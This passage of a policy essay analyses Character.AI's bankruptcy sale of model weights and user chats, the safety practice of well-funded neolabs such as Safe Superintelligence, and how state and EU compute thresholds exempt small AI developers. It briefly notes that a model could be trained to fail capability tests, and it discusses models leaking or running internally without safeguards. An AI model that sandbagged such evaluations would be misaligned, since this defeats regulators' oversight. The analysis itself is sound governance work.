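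In November 2025, while losing millions a month, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chats. Hindustan Times' *Teens Are Saying Tearful Goodbyes to Their AI Companions* reports that executives had seen the chatbots follow safety guidelines less reliably in long conversations. The company lost users it badly needed, but by then it faced lawsuits and investigations, so it had a financial reason to act as well as a moral one.

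### What the buyers get

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and held an auction on December 1. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the app and business. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology. Both sales still need the judge's approval at a hearing due to start on December 7. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) gives December 31 as the approximate closing date.

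| Buyer | Price | What it gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence to the language models of the time; both founders and some researchers | The app and most of the staff |
| Disney, 2026 | $20 million | Perpetual, non-exclusive licence to parts of the technology, including moderation and age-checking systems | The website and user data |
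| Smirks and Pangs, 2026 | $24.7 million in cash, $32 million in all | Brand, website, apps, AI models, and adult users' accounts and chats | Accounts and data of under-18s |

The sale to Smirks and Pangs includes model weights. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that the November purchase contract covers AI models and their parameters (weights), training data, software and chats. Many of these models are probably adapted from open-weight ones, since Character.AI had stopped developing its own, but the list may also include older models that it trained itself.

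Disney seems to have wanted the people more than the technology. It offered jobs to 66 employees, most of the remaining staff, at a total of $60 million a year, three times the one-off price of its licence. Smirks and Pangs's initial contract required it to hire only Character.AI's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The weights and the people who understood them were therefore going to different companies.

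### Whose interests a bankruptcy court protects

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside its ordinary business after notice and a hearing. The company often starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million as the stalking horse and would have received $350,000 if another bidder had won. The auction more than doubled the cash price.

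The main purpose of a bankruptcy sale is to raise money for the people the company owes. In a 2025 case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recorded that a bankrupt company had justified its sale as "value-maximizing" for itself and its estate, meaning the property available to pay creditors. The company chose the "highest and best" bid. A bid can be "best" for reasons other than price, such as the bidder's ability to pay.

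Buyers also usually avoid the seller's old debts. In US Magnesium's bankruptcy, the Delaware bankruptcy court's *Order (A) Approving the Purchase Agreement* authorised a sale "free and clear" of liens and claims. This attracts bidders who would otherwise fear inheriting the seller's lawsuits. A Russian-language article, *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), reports that legal risks had deterred earlier potential buyers of Character.AI. Under the draft order for the Disney deal, the lawsuits would stay with the old company. People harmed by the chatbots could then claim against whatever money that company had left, alongside its other creditors.

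### What the privacy review covers

If a bankruptcy sale of personal data may conflict with the company's privacy policy, the judge can have a consumer privacy ombudsman examine it. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains why the judge appointed one for Character.AI. The company's policy let it disclose data when selling its assets, but a notice on its website told users that it did not sell personal information for money. One of its chatbots had also apparently promised that a conversation would stay "just between you and me".

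The ombudsman reports on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy and how to limit any loss, and the judge then decides. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the judge chose the company's narrower version of the ombudsman's duties over the broader one the states wanted.

On November 20, a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale or at least exclude the most sensitive data. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the sale involved chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had written about suicide, self-harm or their medical history. The states objected that the contract did not bind the buyer to Character.AI's privacy policy or to users' deletion requests after the sale. Character.AI had stated in the contract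 that its policies allowed the buyer to go on using the data for the same purposes.

After the auction, the company announced that no minors' accounts or data would go to the buyer. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, it also said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because adults' chats would move only so that those users could keep using the service. The states got part of what they had asked for, but adults' chats remained in the sale.

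Such protections can reduce what a buyer will pay. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, the ombudsman recommended that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before receiving their data. Barnes & Noble replied that this would destroy the value of the deal. But buyers may still accept conditions. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a coalition of 28 states objected to the sale of about 15 million customers' data, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado joins multistate legal fight to protect genetic information* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that the winning bidders agreed to pay $305 million and accept new limits on how the data is used.

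### Whether a buyer of weights must keep the safeguards

The privacy review does not cover model weights in themselves. It could apply if a model had memorised users' chats, but a model that could help someone make a weapon may contain no personal information. Section 363 does not require a buyer to maintain a model's safeguards, test it before release or keep its weights secure. A judge could attach such conditions to a sale, but someone would first have to propose them and show why they were needed.

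The states also objected on grounds other than privacy. Federal law (28 U.S.C. § 959(b)) requires a bankrupt company to manage its property as state law requires. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI therefore could not transfer the platform without the safeguards in state consumer-protection and chatbot laws. The judge has not yet ruled on the sale. Even if the states succeed, these laws would do little about a buyer who used the weights privately for something else, because they mostly protect the users of a chatbot service.

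The new owner must also obey any laws that apply to its own business. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, about when the sale should close. But Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary. In Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Mills warns that a future buyer could reverse them.

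### If the company had owned a highly capable model

Neither failure seems to have created a dangerous system. VERSES left no known system that needed containing. Character.AI's chatbots had been linked to serious harm, but the harm came from how the company offered them to vulnerable people. In its last years, the company used the kind of model anyone can download, so selling its weights gives the buyer little beyond what is already free.

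Selling a secret model with dangerous capabilities would be different. Suppose one bidder offers $20 million and would keep the safeguards, while another offers $25 million and would remove them to save money. If the second bidder's plan adds a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage to other people, the expected harm is $50 million, ten times the extra money for creditors. The auction would cause this risk shifting even if the founders had been careful. The judge could treat the safer bid as the better one, but might have no evidence of the danger.

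The sale process could also spread the model before anyone bought it, because a bidder who received the weights for inspection could keep a copy. The seller could instead let bidders test the model on the seller's computers. Licensing can also spread a model, because a company can sell copies of the same weights to several buyers. Character.AI licensed its technology to Google in 2024 and then arranged two more deals in 2026. If each holder of a dangerous model had an independent 2% chance of leaking it each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 5.9% with three holders.

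Bankruptcy sales leave little time to check a buyer. Smirks and Pangs, formed on November 13, became the proposed stalking horse the next day, 23 days before the final sale hearing began. The US Trustee (the Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcies) and the ombudsman objected to the secrecy about who was backing the company, and the court then learned that the backer was Octave. National-security officials might block a foreign buyer, but a domestic one could have poor security too.

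### What a wind-down plan would need

In October, Character.AI said it would close its platform if nobody made a suitable bid. Closing a website does not delete a model's weights from the company's servers and backups. Detailed public plans for winding down a highly capable model are hard to find, but the two failures suggest what such a plan would need.

A project first needs to set money aside early. Suppose a small project needs five people for three months to secure and shut down its model, at $20,000 each per month, plus $50,000 a month for storage and security. The total is $450,000. If the project's costs normally exceed its revenue by $500,000 a month, setting aside this reserve means it runs out of operating money only 27 days sooner. The project would have to keep the reserve where creditors could not reach it, such as in a separate trust, and start the shutdown while it could still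 pay everyone. VERSES left wages unpaid and lost executives, which shows how quickly a company can lose the staff it needs for this work.

The plan also has to settle, before the company is insolvent, whether to delete the model or transfer it. A bankrupt company must preserve its assets for creditors, so it could not simply delete a model that someone wanted to buy. An earlier agreement with investors and lenders could require deletion or give a trusted laboratory the right to take custody of the model. A transfer agreement would need to cover security, testing, resale and the removal of safeguards, and name an outside body that could enforce it.

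Deletion only works if the company knows where every copy is. It would need a current list that includes backups, earlier versions from training, and copies held in cloud accounts, on employees' computers or by outsiders. Somebody independent would have to check the deletions and keep the remaining copies secure in the meantime. The people who know the systems must stay long enough to help. According to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026), Disney's deal included a similar arrangement, under which former Character.AI employees whom Disney had hired would help the platform "safely operate" for a limited time.

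If nobody wants the model, a bankrupt company can ask to abandon it because it costs more to keep than it is worth. The US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a case about a waste-oil site contaminated with toxic chemicals. The Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that reasonably protects public health or safety from identified hazards. A court might apply the same rule to a dangerous model, but only if the state already had a law treating such models as a hazard.

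## Safe Superintelligence and other small laboratories with large budgets

While VERSES was failing to find an investor in 2026, other small teams without products were raising a billion dollars or more. Investors call such companies neolabs, meaning recently founded independent AI research laboratories, usually started by well-known researchers and funded before they have a product. If small projects are careless because they lack money, neolabs should be among the most careful AI developers.

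Flapping Airplanes, an American neolab, raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later in the year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes what is probably the same company, which investors valued at $6 billion. The $1 billion is around $40 million per employee. The company is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and compute. If it finds them and the methods spread, much poorer teams will be able to afford more capable models, so its success could remove some of the protection that high costs now provide.

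### How many neolabs there are

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that were founded over two years and had raised $23 billion in total. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that at most ten of them (fewer than 35%) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Other counts are higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding over three years. The venture firm Leonis Capital found 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina's Chinese version of its report, but its count included robotics and AI-for-science companies. All three counts average roughly $800 million to $1 billion per laboratory, although a few very large deals pull the average up.

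Many neolabs are not trying to build AGI. Radical Ventures, which invests in several of them, attributes only $15 billion to those pursuing general intelligence. One of these is Ineffable Intelligence, which wants AI to learn by trial and error instead of from human text. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever first round of venture capital.

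### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's research, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 50, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, which is at the upper end of what counts as a small AGI project. On its website, SSI sets an aim beyond AGI, promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

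SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in July 2026. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* puts it at $5 billion, citing Bloomberg. Including that figure, SSI has raised about $8 billion, which is 60 times what OpenAI received in donations in its first five years.

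Even $8 billion can run out, because compute costs much more than salaries. SSI's spending is not public, but suppose, for illustration, that its 50 employees cost $2 million each per year and its compute costs $150 million. It would spend $250 million a year, and $8 billion would last 32 years. Nvidia's investment is meant to give SSI ten times as much compute. If compute costs also rose tenfold, SSI would spend $1.6 billion a year, and the money would last five years.

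SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by November 14, 2026, more than two years after its founding, according to FutureSearch (2026). This is unusual even for a neolab. SSI said in July that its research was ready for larger experiments. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes Levy's description of the plan: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer."

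### The argument that patient money protects safety

A company that sells AI has to keep releasing better products. Each release takes researchers away from longer-term work, and every week of testing delays revenue. SSI instead found investors who agreed from the start to wait. It says its business model insulates safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", so it can "scale in peace".

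Three months of testing would use 75% of the time left to a team with four months of money, but only 5% for a team with five years of money. SSI has also resisted some temptations, turning down Meta's attempt to buy it in 2025 and going without revenue for more than two years.

But SSI could still feel pressure to be first. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". In Armstrong's race model, teams cut safety to beat their rivals, even without any need for revenue. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and still hoped to profit immensely from AGI. Another asked whether it was a disturbing pattern for unhappy engineers to leave one AI company and start another that claims to be safer. Every such company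 adds a competitor to the race, which lowers everyone's level of safety in the simplest version of Armstrong's model.

It was also unclear at the start how SSI would repay its investors. Hetzner (2024) noted that the company had not said whether it would cap their profits, as OpenAI had done. Investors who put in billions of dollars presumably expect a very large return, which a superintelligence that stays in the laboratory would not provide.

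Having no products also has a disadvantage for safety. A company with millions of users learns about many of its system's faults from complaints, failures and lawsuits, whereas a laboratory without users has to find them all itself. SSI first planned to release nothing before superintelligence, but Sutskever softened this position in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". He also described a system that would keep learning after its release. Gradual release would give SSI some of the feedback it now lacks. However, a system that keeps learning may behave differently a month after its developers tested it, so SSI would have to keep testing it.

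### Astera and Sentient

The Astera Institute funds its AGI programme with philanthropic money, so it has no investors to repay. Dileep George, who leads the programme, works on AI inspired by the brain. He co-founded Vicarious, a robotics company that was included in the 2020 survey and that Google later bought. According to Goertzel, Astera has committed more than $1 billion to the programme, but donors may not pay such a commitment in full. OpenAI's donors did not pay all of the $1 billion they had pledged.

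Goertzel counts George among the researchers who have concluded that making language models larger will not be enough for AGI. He writes that Astera's mission statement reads almost like a paraphrase of what he and his OpenCog colleagues argued 15 to 20 years ago. He mentions Astera only briefly, as a sign that the field is moving toward his view, and does not describe its safety practice.

That practice could matter a great deal, because Byrnes warns that brain-like AI is the kind most likely to become superintelligent suddenly and on little hardware. The same warning may apply to SSI, whose research Sutskever says focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. If Byrnes is right, the research itself is the most worrying thing about these two programmes, and their money mainly determines how soon it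 succeeds.

The Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit, offers $42 million in grants and investments to developers, researchers and start-ups that are building AGI in the open, instead of building one large laboratory itself. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) gives the foundation's motive as a belief that a handful of corporations should not control the future of intelligence. This belief is close to Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI.

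The whole fund is about 0.5% of what SSI has raised. Divided equally among 40 teams, it would give each about $1 million, enough to pay a few programmers for a year or two and adapt existing open-weight models, but far too little to train a frontier model. Such a fund therefore creates more small projects without making any of them rich. Anyone could copy and alter what these projects publish, so safety would depend more on the least careful user than on the average one.

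A fund like this is also in a good position to improve safety, because its recipients need the money. It could pay for an outside test of every system and hold back the last part of each grant until the team had fixed any serious faults. At $20,000 each, testing 40 systems would cost $800,000, or about 2% of the fund. It is unclear whether Sentient sets any such conditions.

### Whether the money has bought visible safety practice

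SSI's public statement of its plans fits on one page. In it, SSI says that it treats safety and capabilities together, as technical problems to be solved through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. It also says that safety will stay "ahead" of capabilities, but gives no way to measure either. The statement does not describe an alignment method, a test that a system must pass, or a result that would make SSI stop, and it contains nothing like OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival.

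GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that when SSI started, Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. The comparison makes clear that he is worried about catastrophes. But nuclear safety also depends heavily on outside regulators, who license and inspect power stations, and operators have to report accidents. SSI has not announced any comparable arrangement.

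In the 2020 survey, a website like SSI's would probably have been enough for a rating of "active" on safety, the highest category. SSI may deserve that rating, but because of its silence, outsiders can't tell whether half of its staff work on alignment or none do. In their joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) and SSI describe the research as a new direction towards "robustly aligned" AI, and say that Nvidia invested after seeing some of it. That is some evidence that the research is promising, but FutureSearch points out that the endorsement comes from a commercial partner and investor, not an independent expert. Nvidia also had more reason to examine whether the research would work than whether it was safe.

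So far, SSI's money has bought a visible increase in compute but no visible safety practice. OpenAI, which faces plenty of commercial pressure, has disclosed more. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had an interest in looking responsible, but its account is specific enough that staff or outside assessors could contradict it. SSI has made no comparably specific claim.

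Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they have a product, but their investors do get evidence about safety. Leonis Capital notes in its report that investors revalue a company after each stage of a drug's clinical trials. The first stage mainly tests whether the drug is safe, so a company that fails it will struggle to raise more money. Neolabs have no such stages. Their investors could create some, for example by paying the second half of an investment only after an independent team had tested the laboratory's security and its plans for containing a dangerous model.

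### Secrecy as a precaution

SSI's defenders could reply that its silence is a safety measure. If Sutskever has found a much more efficient way to build AI, publishing it would help careless developers. He made a similar argument at OpenAI in 2016.

In Armstrong's model, a race can be much more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, which also gives some support to secrecy. A laboratory that publishes no benchmark scores gives its rivals less reason to take risks to overtake it.

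Both arguments are good reasons to hide algorithms and test scores, but much weaker reasons to hide safety rules. SSI could announce that it will not train a larger model until an outside team has tried to steal the weights of the last one, and competitors would learn almost nothing about its research. It could also show the details to a few people in confidence, as it did with Nvidia.

Secrecy about safety can even make a race worse. OpenAI complains in its November statement that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful may assume they are not and hurry its own work.

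SSI also has a financial reason to stay quiet. Thinking Machines Lab, a neolab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had a product. Verdict reports that its first product, a tool for customising language models released in October 2025, lowered expectations. A company can avoid this risk by showing nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how much of SSI's secrecy is due to caution and how much to financial interest.

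### Whether early research needs less testing

Another reply is that SSI has nothing to test yet. A small experimental model that can barely do arithmetic doesn't need a three-month safety review or long reports. This defence was reasonable in 2024, but it became weaker in July 2026, when SSI announced that its research was worth scaling up and that it would have ten times as much compute within a year. The best time to set a rule for stopping is before such an increase, because nobody yet has an exciting result to protect.

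Keeping a model inside the laboratory does not make it safe either, because thieves could steal its weights or it could cause harm through the computers that researchers let it use. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies often run models internally without safeguards. Their warning is about the industry, not SSI in particular, but it is relevant to any plan to do most of the work in private.

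FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028. It also expects SSI to match the frontier around April 2031, possibly without having released anything. These are guesses about a company that FutureSearch admits it finds mysterious. If they are roughly right, a rule that requires testing only before release would not apply to SSI during the years when testing was most needed.

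### What stays fragile when there is plenty of money

A neolab's value lies mostly in a few people. Leonis Capital compares pricing one to an auction of researchers who have left large companies. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion largely because of Sutskever's record, but SSI has no public rules that would bind him if he changed his mind about safety, or his successor if he became ill.

Larger companies can also hire these people away. After Meta failed to buy SSI, Gross left in June 2025 to join Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Thinking Machines lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta by October 2025, and co-founder Luke Metz and technology chief Barret Zoph to OpenAI in January 2026. Radical Ventures writes that established companies may offer ten times the pay when a neolab gets into trouble. SSI can keep its research off the internet, but researchers who leave still know it, so its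 secrecy depends on keeping its staff.

Investors who agree to wait for a product can change their minds. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports an estimate that some of SSI's backers are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The article also repeats one investor's claim that SSI would launch a model within days, which was wrong, so the report of pressure may be unreliable too. The French startup H Company is a clearer warning. Three of its five co-founders left after it had raised $220 million. They cited "operational differences", but Verdict reports a belief that investors had too much control over the company's direction.

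SSI used to rely mainly on Google's chips, but it now also depends on Nvidia for hardware. Nvidia is both its supplier and a major investor, much as Microsoft was for OpenAI. Radical Ventures argues that guaranteed access to compute over several years is now harder for neolabs to get than money. A supplier with that much influence could insist on safety conditions, but it earns more when its customers train larger models.

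A high valuation can make it harder for a laboratory to stop. Radical Ventures warns that some failing neolabs will have "too much altitude to seek a soft landing", meaning that nobody will pay a price their investors can accept. If SSI's research disappointed and somebody offered $5 billion for the company, that would be a huge sum for 50 people and no product, but still $3 billion less than investors had put in. Venture investors often have the right to get their money back before founders receive anything. If SSI's investors have that right, the founders would get nothing from the sale and would have a financial reason to try one more large training run instead. The founders of a nearly bankrupt company would have much the same incentive, but SSI's founders could afford to train a far more powerful model.

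## Laws that exempt small AI developers

A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and still be exempt from the strictest part of California's AI safety law, because that part applies only to developers with high revenue. Hobbyists and poor teams are exempt from the whole law because they use too little compute. New York and the European Union also rely mainly on compute to decide which models need oversight for catastrophic risk.

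### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that takes

10<sup>26</sup> / (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or 69 million hours on one chip.

At $3 an hour, the run costs about $210 million, however many chips share the work.

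*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies they control or that control them. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover testing, outside review and the security of unreleased weights. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

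A frontier developer with less revenue must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and languages, but it doesn't have to publish safety tests. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. The one enforceable rule for smaller frontier developers is that they may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Those employees can sue if they are punished.

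The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold counts compute used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. However, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's very large model is probably not covered. A company that buys a frontier model's weights from a bankrupt developer and trains nothing itself also seems not to be covered.

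New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's two tiers but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Large developers face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

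Under the earlier version, a laboratory with ample funding but little revenue could have counted as a large developer. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

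### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with no revenue can still face a large fine.

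Under the EU AI Act, providers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act also excludes models made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Small companies get simpler ways to comply but are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with 30 staff, $2 billion in the bank and no revenue can therefore qualify if no larger company owns too much of it.

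### Attempts at a federal override

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts so far to override them. The order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

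The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is rewriting this clause so that it would not override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the chances of her version, although the president could veto it.

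Small projects have little at stake in this dispute, because the bill as introduced covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The White House opposed Utah's failed HB 286 even though it used the same threshold and put the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

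### Three invented developers

A hobbyist might fine-tune an open-weight model on one RTX 4090 for two weeks and post the result online. At full speed, the card performs about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in that time, a millionth of California's threshold.

If a ten-person team had a new learning method like the one Byrnes expects and trained its system on ten data-centre chips for ten weeks, it would use 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is about 1/170 of the EU threshold and 1/1,700 of the American one.

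A thirty-person laboratory has raised $2 billion and has no revenue. It has spent about $620 million training a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which it has not yet released.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Not covered | Not covered | No duties as a model provider, because the fine-tuning is too small to count as making a new model |
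| Ten-person team | Not covered | Not covered | Few or no duties, unless the Commission designates the model after release |
| Thirty-person laboratory | Must report critical incidents and protect safety staff who speak up; must publish basic facts on release; no fines | Must report incidents within 72 hours and publish basic facts on release, if the model has a link to New York; no fines | Full systemic-risk duties and possible fines once it offers the model in the EU; largely exempt before then |

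The EU entries for the hobbyist and the team rely partly on Commission guidelines from 2025. Under these guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also suggest 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, and the team's system is below that.

The ten-person team could be the most dangerous of the three if Byrnes is right, and only the hobbyist has fewer legal duties. If he is wrong, the laboratory probably matters most, and neither American law requires it to test its model. The EU's rules are much stricter, but they largely exempt a model that stays in the laboratory.

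### Why lawmakers exempt small developers

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance could be a serious burden for small companies because its cost doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. Suppose a safety specialist and an outside review cost $300,000 a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.06% of it on them. For a team with $600,000 in the bank and a monthly loss of $50,000, the same expense would raise the loss to $75,000 and cut the runway from twelve months to eight. Such a requirement would add to the pressure to release early, although the team would at least have somebody working on safety.

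Complying with different laws in many states is even harder for a small company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive warned that inconsistent rules could impose especially high costs on smaller businesses and drive some services out of certain states. The point about small businesses is plausible, though CCIA also represents large companies, which would benefit from fewer state rules too. If independent projects closed, their researchers might move to the few companies that could afford compliance.

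Most small projects also seem to be harmless. None of those that had disappeared by the 2020 survey is known to have left behind a dangerous system. Inspecting thousands of hobbyists would take time that officials could spend on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Other laws still apply to developers who are exempt from frontier-AI law, so a hobbyist who uses a model for fraud or extortion still commits a crime.

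### Harm below the thresholds

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that compute thresholds leave serious security holes. Puri downloaded benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that such scores may overstate the gain in useful ability.

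Puri then estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri took a real case of each kind, such as an automated campaign around the Brexit vote with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts, and broke it into pieces of text, images and audio. Puri then measured how much computing each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied uncertain quantities such as the length of a post. Ten V100s would be enough for any of the campaigns, even at the highest estimate, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

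The calculation shows that such a campaign is affordable, but not that it would work. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. Some evidence suggests they are, including an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Puri's study is also mainly about criminals who run existing models, whereas a small AGI project is more likely to cause this kind of harm by releasing a model. Fraud and disinformation are serious, but much less severe than the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. Puri suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might also take little compute, but did not simulate that case.

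Algorithmic progress also weakens a fixed compute threshold. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, which is the usual estimate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train when SB 53 passed in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> by September 2029. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the cost would fall from $210 million to about $700,000, though it may fall more slowly for small teams.

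California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. One of its tasks is to make sure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. This would be a good opportunity to address laboratories that have billions of dollars but no revenue. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to act on them.

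The simplest fix would be to count a developer as large if it met either the revenue test or New York's original test of $100 million spent on training compute. The thirty-person laboratory would then need a safety plan and face fines for ignoring it. This would barely affect ordinary research, since hardly any university group or hobbyist spends that much on compute. The hobbyist and the ten-person team would still be exempt.

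### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead apply to any model that shows certain abilities in tests, such as breaking into computers or helping make a weapon. This would cover a powerful system even if it was built with very little compute. The EU has a limited version of this in the Commission's power to designate models, but officials first have to learn that a model is dangerous.

Puri points out that good tests require much expertise and quickly go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail them. A ten-person team might also have nothing alarming to test until shortly before its system became dangerous. The trigger would work better for the hobbyist, who starts with a model whose abilities others have already measured.

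False alarms would be the main harm to ordinary research. Suppose regulators test 5,000 open models, five of which are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones, so about 96% of the developers who had to stop for a fuller review would have harmless models. That may be acceptable if the review takes a week and the state pays for it, but a three-month review could force a team with four months of funding to shut down.

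### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

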